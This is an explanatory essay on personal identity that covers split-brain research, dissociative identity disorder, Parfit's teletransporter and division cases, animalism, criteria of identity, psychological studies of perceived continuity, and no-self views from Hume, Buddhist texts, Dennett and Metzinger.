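Bekir and colleagues compared TJ and two other patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre at the back intact. In one test, an experimenter touched a patient's finger and the patient had to indicate the same place, either on that hand or on the other one. The three patients with complete cuts were right on 36 of 38 trials when they used the same hand, but on only 7 of 41 when they used the other. BT made no mistakes in 10 trials of each kind. He also did well on the tests of vision and language, although anatomists had thought that his remaining fibres mainly carried visual information.

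Bekir and colleagues regard the complete-cut results as support for the textbook account and for Volz's explanation of Pinto's findings. The support is limited because some tests had only a few trials and the patients differed. One of the three patients, NR, named three of five objects in his left hand. The researchers counted this as a failure because it just missed statistical significance, but a patient with no transfer between the hemispheres should have done much worse.

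Brain scans are consistent with BT's performance. Tyler Santander and colleagues reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) that a small remnant can keep activity in the two hemispheres coordinated. After a complete cut, most of this coordination is gone. A later abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, on eight patients, reports that some networks for sensation and movement still looked coordinated after a complete cut, even though the patients failed behavioural tests. Coordinated activity does not by itself show that the hemispheres are communicating, since it could arise just because both receive the same sights and sounds. The researchers therefore also scanned patients while they watched a film.

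In a university press release, *New findings in split-brain science*, Fernandez (2025) announced that minimal connections "can unify consciousness". Neither the scans nor the tests measured consciousness, so this conclusion needs the further premise that hemispheres share one consciousness if they share information well enough. Hardly anyone would dispute this in BT's case, because we already assume it about healthy people. But it doesn't follow that hemispheres have *two* consciousnesses if they share information badly, which is the claim in dispute in TJ's case.

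Christof Koch told a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium that these patients support integrated information theory. The theory implies that if a surgeon cut the fibres one at a time, there would be a single consciousness until each hemisphere had a higher Φ than the whole brain, and then there would be two. A sharp difference between patients with a few fibres left and patients with none fits this prediction. However, Bekir and colleagues note that sudden thresholds are common in complex systems, so other theories could also account for the result.

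### Two streams, one, or something else?

In this debate, a stream of consciousness is a set of experiences that someone has together, such as the taste of coffee and the noise of a café. Volz and colleagues think that split-brain patients have two streams. The right hemisphere can match pictures to words and remember them, and Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that it does so without experience. They also cite a 1994 experiment by Steven Luck and colleagues, in which people searched an array of patterns for a target. Split-brain patients searched about twice as fast when half the array was on each side of the midline, as if they were carrying out two searches at once. Healthy people were no faster when the array was divided.

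Supporters of two streams of consciousness have to explain why split-brain patients behave so much like single people. In 1972 Jerre Levy and colleagues showed patients faces made from the left half of one person's face and the right half of another's. The patients nearly always gave a single answer. They tended to choose the face on the left when matching pictures and the face on the right when naming someone. Nothing in their words or expressions suggested that a second observer disagreed. Supporters can reply that the two streams usually have the same content, because both hemispheres belong to a body in one place. Bayne doubts that this is enough, since the streams would still differ in thoughts and intentions, which should cause conflicts.

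Pinto's one-stream view easily explains normal behaviour and answers with either hand. It has more difficulty explaining why a person who experiences both "key" and "ring" at once can't say so. De Haan and colleagues compare her possible experience to watching a film whose sound is out of sync. The comparison is imperfect because someone watching such a film can usually report both the picture and the sound. Victor Lamme's theory separates experience from the ability to report it and, if correct, gives the one-stream view a better explanation.

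Bayne prefers a *switch model*, which Levy proposed after giving up her two-stream interpretation. Consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention shifts, so the patient is aware of "ring" when she speaks and of "key" when her left hand chooses, but never of both at once. This explains why nobody objected to the answers about the faces. It also fits evidence that giving one hemisphere a demanding task can interfere with the other's performance, as if both drew on the same limited attention.

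Patients rarely mention such abrupt changes, though you might expect them to notice. Bayne suggests that brain damage can also remove the ability to notice. In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked patients who ignored everything on their left to imagine standing in Milan's cathedral square. The patients named only the buildings on the right. When they imagined the square from the opposite end, they named only the buildings they had just left out, without seeming to notice anything odd. Luck's result is harder for Bayne to explain. He would probably have to say that one of the two searches was unconscious.

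The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in a split-brain patient. He thought that the right hemisphere's behaviour was too intelligent to be unconscious, that the patients were too disconnected in experiments to have one mind, and that they were too well coordinated in ordinary life to have two. He also found it implausible that a second mind appeared when an experimenter flashed words on a screen and vanished when the experiment ended.

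Michael Lockwood later developed a version of this idea called *partial unity*. Suppose the patient feels the chair under her while the words appear. On Lockwood's view, she might experience "key" together with the chair, and "ring" together with the chair, but not "key" together with "ring". This fits the mixture of shared and unshared information better than two separate streams do. Bayne agrees that it fits better but doubts that the idea makes sense, because if two experiences each occur together with a third, it seems they must also occur together with each other. He grants that some people don't share this intuition and that others would give the data more weight.

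### Could an experiment decide?

De Haan and colleagues propose letting a patient choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, much as Adrian Owen's unresponsive patient imagined playing tennis. A computer would try to read a choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers with no preferences would agree about a quarter of the time. If the hemispheres repeatedly made different choices at the same moment, this would be strong evidence against both the one-stream view and the switch model.

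Bayne or Pinto could still say that one of the choices was unconscious, but they would need a reason to treat the right hemisphere differently from Owen's patient, whom most people accept was conscious because she could follow instructions in this way. If the hemispheres always agreed, that would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because they might share a habit, such as preferring the first option, or one might pick up cues from the other.

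It is much harder to see how an experiment could distinguish two complete streams from partial unity. If the patient has a headache, then on Lockwood's view there may be one headache, experienced together with both "key" and "ring". A supporter of two streams can say that there are two headaches, exactly alike, one in each stream. We can count identical billiard balls by their locations, but a headache may involve activity in both hemispheres even in a healthy person, so such activity would not show that there were two headaches. Unless someone finds another way to count experiences, this part of the dispute will depend on arguments about what makes an experience one or two.

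### Dissociative identity disorder

Soon after the operation, some split-brain patients have a hand that seems to act on its own. It may, for example, reach for clothes they don't want to wear. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that these patients find this a nuisance and don't report another personality taking over. People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, do report something like that. The diagnosis requires two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory that ordinary forgetting can't explain. Psychiatrists disagree about how much childhood trauma and suggestion each contribute to the disorder.

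Patients often say that one identity cannot remember what another has done. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested this in 2003 by having 31 patients learn words in one identity and take a memory test in another. Twenty-one said the second identity had no memory at all of the learning session. But as a group, the patients recalled and recognised the words as well as healthy people who had learned them in the ordinary way.

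Identities might share neutral words more easily than personal memories, so in 2012 Huntjens and colleagues timed 11 patients' responses to details of their own lives that one identity knew and another claimed not to know. The second identity's responses showed signs of recognition. These results count against the claim that the memories are truly unavailable, at least for this kind of material. The patients were not necessarily lying, because a person can sincerely feel that she remembers nothing while the information still affects what she does. The studies also don't establish whether memories of severe trauma are any less available.

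Other evidence suggests that the identities differ in more than what patients say about them. In 2003 Simone Reinders and colleagues scanned the brains of 11 women while the women listened to an account of a traumatic event. Blood flow differed depending on whether the woman was in an identity that regarded the memory as her own. The paper's title began "One brain, two selves", which is reasonable if "selves" means two ways of experiencing and describing one's life. Concluding that there were two people would require a further premise, since the same person's brain can respond differently when she is frightened and when she is calm.

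The memory results don't settle the number of people either. Even if one identity really had no access to another's memories, we could conclude that there were two people only by adding the same bridge premise as in the case of the husband with amnesia, that people persist by memory.

### "There are two people in there"

Experimenters can check parts of a claim about how many selves a split-brain patient has. They can find out which information reaches both hemispheres, and in the patient TJ a good deal does not. They may also be able to find out whether the hemispheres make separate choices at the same time. It is harder to establish whether the right hemisphere's choices come with experience, because the answer depends partly on which theory of consciousness is right. The patient's assurance that she feels like one person doesn't settle this, since her left hemisphere produces the words.

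Proof that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness would show that there are two minimal selves, if every stream has its own subject, but it would not show that there are two people. On the biological view there would still be one person, because there is one organism. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains* that each patient has two minds, each with its own experiences and intentions, but is still one person like the rest of us. Another philosopher might say that a person is a mind and count two people. The two philosophers could agree about every experimental result and about the number of minds, so no further test on the patient would show which of them was right.

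## Claims about being the same person over time

If you point to a child in an old class photograph and say "That's me", a relative or a school register can usually confirm it. The claim is about numerical identity, so it can be true however little you and the child have in common. You can check it without a philosophical theory because in ordinary life the evidence agrees. The child's body grew into yours, and a chain of memories, beliefs and habits connects the two of you. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if either, *makes* you the child in the photograph. To see what their answers imply, they imagine cases in which one continues without the other.

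### The psychological view

In the 1690s, John Locke argued that a person extends as far back in time as her consciousness of what she has done. Philosophers usually take "consciousness" here to mean memory. On that reading, you are the same person as the child in an old photograph if you can remember something the child did or felt.

Thomas Reid objected to Locke's memory criterion with the story of an officer who was flogged at school for robbing an orchard. When he won a battle as a young man, he still remembered the flogging. As an old general, he remembered the battle but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's criterion, the general is the young officer and the young officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

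Supporters of the memory theory usually respond by counting chains of memories. On this version, the general is the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. But nobody remembers anything from dreamless sleep, so even this version implies that you are not the person who was asleep in your bed last night. Most supporters therefore add other links, such as beliefs and intentions that last through the night.

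Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a well-known psychological account of being the same person over time. On this account, you are strongly connected to someone who existed yesterday if you have at least half as many direct psychological links to them as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. You persist through overlapping chains of these strong connections, as long as the connections have the right kind of cause and the chain does not branch.

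Joseph Butler raised another problem in the eighteenth century. You can only remember your own experiences. If someone else robbed the orchard, you may seem to remember doing it, but you don't. We therefore have to know whether you were the robber before we can say whether you remember the robbery, so memory can't explain what makes you the robber. Parfit replies with an imaginary case in which surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into the brain of Jane, who has never been to Italy. She now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul has kept a newspaper that reports it. Parfit says Jane *quasi-remembers* the lightning, meaning that she seems to remember an experience that somebody had, and that this experience caused her apparent memory in the right way. This definition doesn't depend on whose experience it was, so the psychological view can use it without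 circular reasoning.

The thought of a brain transplant draws many people to this view. Suppose surgeons put your brain into another person's empty skull. The patient who wakes up remembers your life, loves your friends and wants to go home to your house. Most people find it natural to say that this is you in a new body.

### The biological view

Eric Olson, who would drop the word "self", thinks the patient who receives your brain is not you. He is an *animalist*, meaning he thinks we are human organisms. An organism doesn't normally follow one of its organs into another body, so if surgeons gave your brain to someone else, you would stay behind with an empty head, just as you would stay behind if they gave away your liver.

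Olson's main argument begins with the animal in your chair, a human organism with a working brain that appears to be reading this sentence. If you are not that animal, then either it can't think, although it has everything physical that a thinker needs, or it thinks as well as you do and there are two readers in the chair. In the second case, you couldn't tell which one you were, since the animal would have the same reasons as you for believing that it was the person and not the animal. He avoids both problems by saying that you are the animal.

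Some supporters of the psychological view reply that "I" refers only to persons, and that nothing counts as a person unless it persists psychologically. If so, when the animal thinks "I am a person", it is thinking about you, and the thought is true. Neither you nor the animal is mistaken, but this reply requires that an intelligent animal can't have a first-person thought about itself.

Animalism also fits what people say about ultrasound pictures. Parents looking at a 12-week-old foetus think they are seeing someone who will later learn to talk. But nobody has any psychological continuity with a foetus that young, so the psychological view implies that none of us was ever a 12-week-old foetus.

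The transplant remains the hardest case for animalists, as most of them admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to make their answer easier to accept. Suppose a tumour will kill you unless surgeons replace your whole brain with a healthy one from a donor. You will lose your memories, plans and preferences, and may acquire the donor's. This would be a terrible loss, but it is not obvious that you couldn't survive it. If the patient with the donor's brain might be you, then a person may not always go with her brain.

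### The teletransporter

Parfit imagines a machine that destroys a man's body while recording the state of every cell in it. The machine sends the record by radio to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button that started the process and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Has the man travelled to Mars, or has he died?

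On the biological view, the passenger dies because the organism is gone. Some supporters of the psychological view agree that he dies, because they think psychological continuity must have its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain. Others accept any reliable cause and say that he arrives safely. Parfit compares the replica's memories to artificial eyes that give a blind person accurate visual experiences. We could refuse to call this "seeing" because the cause is unusual, but it would be just as good as seeing.

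In a second version, which Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner doesn't destroy the passenger's body but damages his heart. He learns that he will die within days, and then talks by video to his replica on Mars. The replica clearly seems to be someone else, because if the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks the first machine was safe, because the events on Mars are the same in both cases. If the replica is someone else when the original is still alive on Earth, it is odd that destroying the original could make the replica the passenger.

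### Division into two

A supporter of the psychological view could try to avoid this trouble by insisting on the normal cause, but the same difficulty arises with parts of a living brain. People can survive the removal of one cerebral hemisphere. Suppose surgeons destroy one of your hemispheres and transplant the other. On the psychological view, the recipient is you. Now suppose they transplant both hemispheres, each into a different empty head. Both recipients have your memories and character, and they have equally good claims to be you. But they are two people, so they can't both be you.

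The most common response is that you survive only if the chain doesn't branch. On this view, neither Lefty nor Righty is you, and the operation ends your existence. This avoids the contradiction, but it has the strange consequence that you would survive if only one hemisphere were transplanted successfully and cease to exist if both were.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed instead that there were two people all along, who shared a body and all their thoughts before the operation. On this view nobody dies, but the number of people in a room today can depend on what surgeons do next year. The view also requires that people are made up of temporal parts, as a football match is made up of two halves, and many philosophers deny this.

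According to the biological view, you are the patient left on the operating table without a cerebrum, provided the rest of the brain keeps the body alive.

### A soul that nobody can detect

Richard Swinburne, who thinks that a person is made up of a soul and a body, asks you to suppose that a surgeon is about to put each half of your brain into a different body. The surgeon will torture one of the resulting people and give the other a fortune, and he asks you beforehand which should get which. You might know what will happen to every cell and memory and still not know how to choose, because you don't know which person will be you. Swinburne concludes that there is a further fact about which person is you, beyond the facts about cells and memories, and he thinks that fact depends on which person has your soul.

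The case shows that we readily believe there is something left to know, but we would feel equally stuck if the question had no answer, so the case doesn't establish that the belief is true.

A soul is also hard to keep track of. Locke and Immanuel Kant both pointed out that one soul could replace another and take over its memories without anyone noticing, including the new soul. Parfit gives an example from the Branch-Line Case, in which the man on Earth thinks "Snow is falling" just before he presses the button. The replica wakes up, seems to remember having that thought, and adds "So it must be cold". The replica believes he had both thoughts, but he had only the second. Our feeling that the same thinker continues from one thought to the next is therefore poor evidence that it does.

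Parfit accepts that there could be evidence for souls. He imagines a Japanese woman who claims to remember living as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age and burying a bracelet beside a particular standing stone. Archaeologists dig there and find the bracelet in ground undisturbed for 2,000 years. If most people could give accurate details of past lives like this, and nobody could find another explanation, we might have to accept that something other than the brain carries memories from one life to another. But no such evidence exists, and there is plenty of evidence that memory depends on the brain.

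A believer can reply that souls don't carry memories, so no observation counts against them. Parfit thinks we should still reject such souls, as we reject water nymphs, because we have no reason to believe in them.

### The same observations, different survivors

The table shows what each view implies about the cases so far.

| Case | Psychological view | Biological view | Soul view |
|---|---|---|---|
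| You lose all your memories but your body lives on | You survive if enough else about your mind continues | You survive | You survive if your soul is still there |
| Another body receives your whole brain | You are the person who has your brain | You stay behind with an empty head | You go wherever your soul goes |
| The teletransporter destroys your body and builds a replica | You survive if a radio signal is the right kind of cause | You die | You survive on Mars only if your soul goes there |
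| Two bodies receive half your cerebrum each | You cease to exist, on the usual version | You stay behind without a cerebrum | You are at most one of the recipients |

As in the dispute about the perfect copy, supporters of all three views could see the teletransporter do just what they expected and still disagree about whether anyone had died. The exception is someone who believes that souls carry memories, because she might expect the traveller to arrive with no memories.

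### Can the question be empty?

Parfit uses a series of imaginary operations to argue that some of these questions, like the one about the restarted club, are empty. In the first, surgeons do nothing to you. In the next, they replace a few of your cells with slightly different ones, so that you lose a few memories and gain a few that match the life of Greta Garbo. Each later operation replaces a few more cells. In the last, the surgeons destroy your body and build a replica of the 30-year-old Garbo from new matter.

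You clearly survive the first operation and clearly don't survive the last. So either a few more cells and one more memory make the difference between life and death somewhere in between, or "Will that person be me?" has no answer for some operations in the middle. Parfit finds the first option harder to believe, because the difference between neighbouring operations is trivial and no experiment could show where the boundary was. We would also have no reason to trust the opinions of the patients in the middle about who they were.

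If the surgeons changed only your memories and character, you might say that you survived throughout because your brain did. If they only replaced your cells with exact duplicates, you might say that you survived because your mind did. Neither answer is available when they change both, because the last patient has none of your cells, memories or character.

Someone who believes in souls can accept the sharp boundary and say it is the point where the soul departs. But if the soul carries the mind, the surgeons should find that small changes make no difference until the patient suddenly becomes a completely different person. What we know about brain damage suggests the change would be gradual. A philosopher who thinks vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries can also resist the argument, without believing in souls.

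Even if Parfit is right about the middle of the series, not every puzzling case has to be empty. An animalist can admit that some operations leave it unclear whether an organism has survived and still say that the teletransporter plainly kills its passengers. But Parfit thinks that if there is no further fact, then "The replica is me" and "The replica is someone exactly like me" can describe the same outcome.

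This is hardest to accept when pain is involved. If you know that one of the patients in the middle will wake up in agony, it seems that either you will feel it or you won't. Parfit agrees that it seems this way but thinks we are mistaken.

### Does identity matter?

Parfit also claims that we shouldn't care about identity for its own sake. Suppose surgeons transplant only one half of your cerebrum and you survive as the recipient. This is as good for you as ordinary survival. If they transplant the other half into another body, the first recipient is no worse off, and a second person also remembers your life and wants to carry out your plans. This outcome can hardly be as bad as death. But on the usual version of the psychological view, neither recipient is you. So you can have everything worth wanting from survival, which Parfit takes to be psychological connection with someone in the future,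 even if no one in the future is you.

Parfit applies this to the man with the damaged heart. The replica loves the man's wife, will look after his children and will finish the book he is writing. According to Parfit, the man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, even though he will die within days and the replica is someone else.

Many people cannot believe this and would still be terrified in the man's place. Lewis accepts that psychological continuity matters but denies that you can have it without identity, or identity without it, because on his view both of the people who shared your body survive the division. An animalist can say that identity matters but other relations matter too, just as a parent may care more about her child's future than her own. No measurement could decide between these views, because they disagree about what we have reason to want.

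### Does "same person" have a single meaning?

Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, suggests that the argument over whether being the same person depends on the body or the mind has lasted so long because the way we talk doesn't support one view over the other. At a funeral, people say "Grandpa is gone", as if he went when his mind did. They also say "There's Grandpa, in the casket", as if he were his body. When pressed to choose, they tend to say that the body is him in a sense and in a sense isn't.

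Thought experiments reveal the same wavering. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described an experimenter who transfers A's memories to B's body and then tortures A's old body. Told this way, A seems to have escaped the torture. Williams then described what happens to A's body differently. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that you will first lose your memories and acquire false ones that fit another person's life. You would surely still be afraid, and the news about your memories might make it worse.

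What a term means can depend on which kinds of thing exist in nature, as well as on how people use it. People who can't tell gold from fool's gold may still mean gold by "gold", because gold is a real kind of stuff and most of what they call "gold" belongs to it. Similarly, a natural kind could in principle fix the meaning of "same person", even if our usage doesn't. Sider doubts that one does, because he thinks bodily continuity and psychological continuity are equally natural, just as Victorian houses are no more of a natural kind than Tudor ones.

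Combining the two criteria doesn't help. If a person survived whenever either body or mind continued, A would be both of the people who exist after the experiment. But when we fear the torture, we also think the person with B's body is not A. Sider concludes that "same person" is indeterminate between the two meanings, so there is no fact about which criterion is correct. His conclusion applies to the whole dispute between bodily and psychological continuity, not only to borderline cases like those in Parfit's series of operations.

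Sider's argument works only if each meaning picks out something real. He thinks each does, because the world contains temporal parts that we can group by body or by mind. If we had souls, "same person" would probably refer to the continuation of a soul, whatever our intuitions were. If the organism is the only thing in your chair, as an animalist may hold, we can point to it and ask what it would survive. Sider's claim about usage is also tentative, since a new thought experiment might show that usage favors one meaning.

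The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller argued in 2004 that conventions partly make persons what they are, so our practices help settle whether someone is the same person over time. These conventions include whose future we plan for, whose pain we dread and whom we hold to a promise. They are so settled in ordinary life that we don't notice them, but we argue about the puzzle cases because they are unsettled there. For example, the members of a society might commute by teletransporter, look forward to arriving and treat the replicas as still married and still in debt. On this view, they may be right that they survive, and people who dread the machine may be right that they themselves would not.

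It sounds absurd that a custom could save someone's life. Conventionalists can reply that a custom affects only whether the experiences on Mars belong to the person who left Earth, not which experiences take place there. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether there is anything more to being the traveller, which the three views disagree about.

### Identity without criteria

All these arguments assume that if people persist, we can say something informative about what their persistence consists in. Merricks denies this in *There Are No Criteria of Identity Over Time* (1998). He recognises his young daughter at dinner by her face, voice and habits. But if aliens had swapped her for a perfect duplicate while she was in the next room, he would have the same evidence and be wrong. His evidence shows who she probably is, as matching fingerprints would, but it isn't what makes her the same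 child. Merricks thinks philosophers began to expect a criterion partly because they use the same word for evidence of identity and for what identity consists in.

Merricks's main argument is that those who believe in a criterion of identity have the burden of proof. Such a criterion is a claim that two different facts *must* always go together, such as that you still exist and that your brain still works. We shouldn't believe this about any two facts without a reason. Nobody thinks, for example, that the Pacific could be larger than the Atlantic only if Columbus sailed to America. Merricks looks for a reason in the case of identity and doesn't find one. For instance, knowing what makes something a cat, perhaps its DNA, doesn't tell us what changes a cat can survive.

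He denies that this makes survival a mystery. You are alive today because you had enough oxygen and didn't step in front of a train. These are good explanations, even though they don't provide a definition.

The philosopher Matt Duncan raises a more troubling objection. If no kind of continuity guarantees identity, you could have ceased to exist last night and someone else could have woken up with your body and memories. Duncan asks how you know that this didn't happen. Xie (2023), in *Brutal Personal Identity*, replies that such remote possibilities don't prevent us from having ordinary knowledge. You know that your daughter is your daughter without ruling out scenarios involving aliens. This seems right for everyday life, but it doesn't help with the teletransporter, where the usual evidence conflicts and Merricks's view gives us no rule for deciding which part of it to trust.

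Sider thinks that there are too many candidate criteria for being the same person over time, and no fact about which of them is correct. Merricks thinks that there is no criterion, but he can still hold that the traveller either is or isn't the passenger.

### What philosophers answer

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 44% of the 1,615 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the psychological view, 19% the biological view and 15% the further-fact view. 32% gave other answers, which could include that there is no fact of the matter.

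They were also divided about particular cases. Of the 1,575 who answered a question about a teletransporter that uses new matter, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. Of the 1,016 who answered one about replacing the brain with a digital emulation, 27% chose survival and 54% chose death. The psychological view was thus more popular than the belief that people would survive such cases, though the two are often associated. These answers can be consistent, since someone can hold the psychological view and insist that psychological continuity must have its normal cause. A philosopher may also expect to survive the teletransporter but not uploading, because she doubts that a computer would be conscious.

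### What psychologists can establish

Psychologists can't observe numerical identity, but they can find out when people feel that they are still the same person and when they think that others are. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, separates the feeling of being the same person from the evidence someone could give for it. After his heart stopped and his brain went without oxygen, Klein's 79-year-old patient D.B. could no longer recall anything he had ever done. When Klein asked whether he felt like the same person as before, D.B. said "not really", because of his memory. But he had no doubt that he had lived a long life, and he hoped to go on living it.

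D.B. also rated his personality consistently, and his ratings agreed with his daughter's ratings of him. Klein suggests that stable knowledge of one's traits may contribute to the feeling of being the same person over time, but he thinks the feeling is basic and doesn't normally rest on evidence. He cites a Russian soldier, Zasetsky, whose head wound had destroyed much of his memory and left him unsure where parts of his body were. Zasetsky worked for years to recover what he had lost, which would make little sense if he hadn't felt that the loss and the recovery were both his.

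These cases are good evidence that people can feel continuous without being able to recall their past. They are weaker evidence about where the feeling comes from, because Klein has to infer it from what a few patients said and did. They don't refute Locke, because if memory made someone the same person, D.B.'s feeling of continuity would be mistaken, as the replica's would be. Klein says that numerical identity is not his subject.

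*Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes research by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols on how people judge whether someone else is still the same person. They first had people read about imaginary cases online, including a brain transplant, and found that moral traits seemed more central to who someone is than other mental abilities. They then asked relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) how far the patient still seemed to be the same person. Changes in moral character had the strongest effect on their answers, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Relatives saw the greatest change in frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and the least in ALS, which mainly affects movement.

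*Putting your money where your self is* cites several studies of real transformations in which moral changes influenced judgements of identity more than changes in memory or other personality traits did. *Are spousal carers’ perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?* reports no correlation between spouses' sense that the relationship had continued and the patient's memory problems.

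It is less clear what people mean when they answer such questions. A wife who says that her husband is no longer the same person may mean only that he has changed, as may the woman whose father "became a different person" after his stroke. *The moral self and moral duties* reports experiments designed to find out whether people are judging identity or only similarity. Its authors think both play a part but accept that their design can't fully separate them.

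Even a study that did separate them would show only what people *believe* about identity. This could matter to Sider, who counts our use of words as part of what fixes their meaning, and to conventionalists, who think our attitudes help to make us the persons we are. It matters much less to a philosopher who thinks identity depends on the organism. According to *Eudaimonia and well-being*, David DeGrazia holds that a human being persists biologically and that what people care about is usually their narrative identity. According to *Withering Minds*, Jeff McMahan thinks a person with Alzheimer's disease continues to exist until the disease destroys the capacity for consciousness. Both could accept all of Strohminger and Nichols's findings. The relatives' answers can help a doctor predict which families will feel they have lost someone, but they don't establish whether the patient has ceased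 to exist.

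## The claim that there is no self

When philosophers argue about whether you would survive the teletransporter, they usually assume that there is someone who might survive. But some philosophers, from ancient India to the present, have argued that there is no self. They don't all deny the same kind of self, so it helps to ask which kind each argument is about.

### Hume looks for himself

In *Of personal identity*, part of a book he published in 1739, Hume answered philosophers who thought that we are conscious of our selves at every moment. He reported that whenever he looked inward he found some particular perception, such as heat, shade, love or pain. He never caught himself without a perception, and he never observed anything except the perception.

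Hume also had an argument that didn't depend on looking inward. He believed every genuine idea comes from an impression, something we have felt or sensed. The idea of a self that stays the same throughout life would have to come from an impression that does the same, but impressions such as pains and moods don't last. Hume concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He accepted that during sound sleep, when his perceptions stopped, he did not exist.

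Hume thought we believe in a lasting self because the mind moves so easily along a series of related things that it mistakes the series for one thing. If a brick church falls into ruin and the parish builds a stone one to a modern design, people may call it the same church, although the two buildings have only the parishioners in common. Hume thought we treat our perceptions in the same way and then invent a soul to justify doing so.

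A year later Hume had doubts. In an appendix reprinted in *Selections on Personal Identity*, he confessed that he was in a "labyrinth". He held that perceptions are separate things and that the mind never observes a real connection between separate things. He could not give up either principle, but while holding both he could not explain what unites the perceptions in one mind.

Hume's search also assumes that a self would be one of the things he perceives. But the self could be what does the perceiving, and a photographer's absence from her own pictures doesn't show that nobody took them. Hume could reply that we have other evidence of photographers, and no reason to believe in a self that nobody can perceive. This is a good reply to someone who believes in a hidden inner self, but not to an animalist, who thinks that Hume was a human organism and that his friends could see him.

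### The monk and the chariot

A Buddhist text describes a debate between the monk Nāgasena and a Greek king, Milinda. In the translation reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *What is a Chariot?*, Nāgasena says that his name is only a convenient label and that no permanent individual lies behind it. The king asks who, then, wears the monk's robes and meditates, and whether killing him would still be murder. He then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his teeth, his brain, his sensations or his consciousness. Nāgasena answers that he is none of these, nor all of them together, nor anything apart from them.

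Nāgasena asks the king how he travelled, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the chariot is the axle, the wheels, the yoke, all the parts together, or something else. The king says no to each, then explains that people use the word "chariot" when those parts are present. Nāgasena replies that people use his name in the same way.

It would be odd to read the chariot story as a proof that chariots don't exist, since the king did arrive in one. Later Buddhist philosophers distinguished conventional truth from ultimate truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, they held that it is conventionally true that there are persons, because it is useful to treat a series of bodily and mental events as one person. For example, someone who identifies with her future self has a reason not to smoke. They held that it is ultimately true only that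 the events occur and cause one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha* also describes the doctrine of non-self as compatible with a conventional self.

Even the denial of persons at the ultimate level may be a later development. Anālayo (2021), in *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha*, compared the Pāli text with a Chinese version that seems to preserve an earlier form. In the Chinese version, Nāgasena never says that there is no person. Anālayo thinks somebody added the denial later, and that the chariot simile originally illustrated only that a person is made of parts.

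If anything made of parts is merely a convention, then so are tables and brains, and the argument shows nothing specific to selves. Anyone who thinks a chariot is as real as its wheels can also think a person is as real as their parts.

The Buddha divided a person into five kinds of element: the body, feelings, perceptions, volitions and consciousness. In one argument he says that a self would be permanent, but none of these elements is permanent, so there is no self. This follows only if a person consists of nothing but these elements. Some scholars think the Buddha left this premise out because he allowed for a self beyond ordinary experience, but the later Buddhist tradition understood him to deny any such self. He did compare people who believe in an unseen inner observer to a man who longs for the most beautiful woman in the world merely because he thinks she must exist.

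The Buddha also argues that we can wish any of the five elements were different, whereas a self would be under its own control. In *No Self?*, Vallicella (2002) examines an argument that combines the two arguments, and objects that its premise about what a self would be like can't be true if its conclusion is. A simpler objection is that we don't have to accept the premise. A woman who lives for 80 years, changes a great deal and can't control her temper is not a self in the Buddha's sense, but he has given no reason to doubt that she exists.

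### Dennett's fiction and Metzinger's model

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) describes the self as an abstraction that we use to make sense of a person's behaviour, much as physicists use a centre of gravity to predict, for instance, when a chair will tip over. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always coincided with one particular iron atom, it would be a mistake to say that the centre of gravity *is* that atom. He thinks that looking for the self among the cells of the brain is the same kind of mistake.

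To show that a self doesn't need another self to create it, Dennett describes a computer that writes novels. It isn't conscious, but it prints "Call me Gilbert" and continues with Gilbert's life story. He then imagines the computer inside a robot that moves about. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes someone like you hitting Gilbert. We can follow Gilbert's adventures and even let him out of a cupboard, although no part of the machine is Gilbert. Dennett thinks our brains produce our autobiographies in a similar way.

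In the abstract of *Artifactual selves* (Dennett, 2016), Dennett calls the self "not an illusion, but rather an abstraction", and compares it to dollars, poems and software, though people often cite him as saying that it is an illusion. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, accepts the comparison with gravity but thinks the self should be the centre of a person's psychology, not only of her story. Neither version shows that experiences lack a subject, since you would feel the baseball bat before telling any story about it, while Gilbert would feel nothing.

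Metzinger denies that selves exist. He explains why we believe otherwise by calling the brain's self-model *transparent*. We don't notice the model, just as we don't notice a clean window, because we can't attend to the earlier stages of processing that produced it. The model represents us as indivisible, as having an unchanging core and as able to exist independently of everything else. Metzinger thinks experiencing ourselves this way was useful in evolution but isn't evidence that we are this way. Since the model explains the experience, he thinks science and philosophy don't need to assume that selves exist.

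Metzinger doesn't count an organism as a self, so an animalist could accept his whole account of the self-model and add that "I" refers to the organism that has that model. They would then agree that an organism with a self-model is sitting in your chair, and most of their remaining disagreement would be about the word "self".

### A self in every experience

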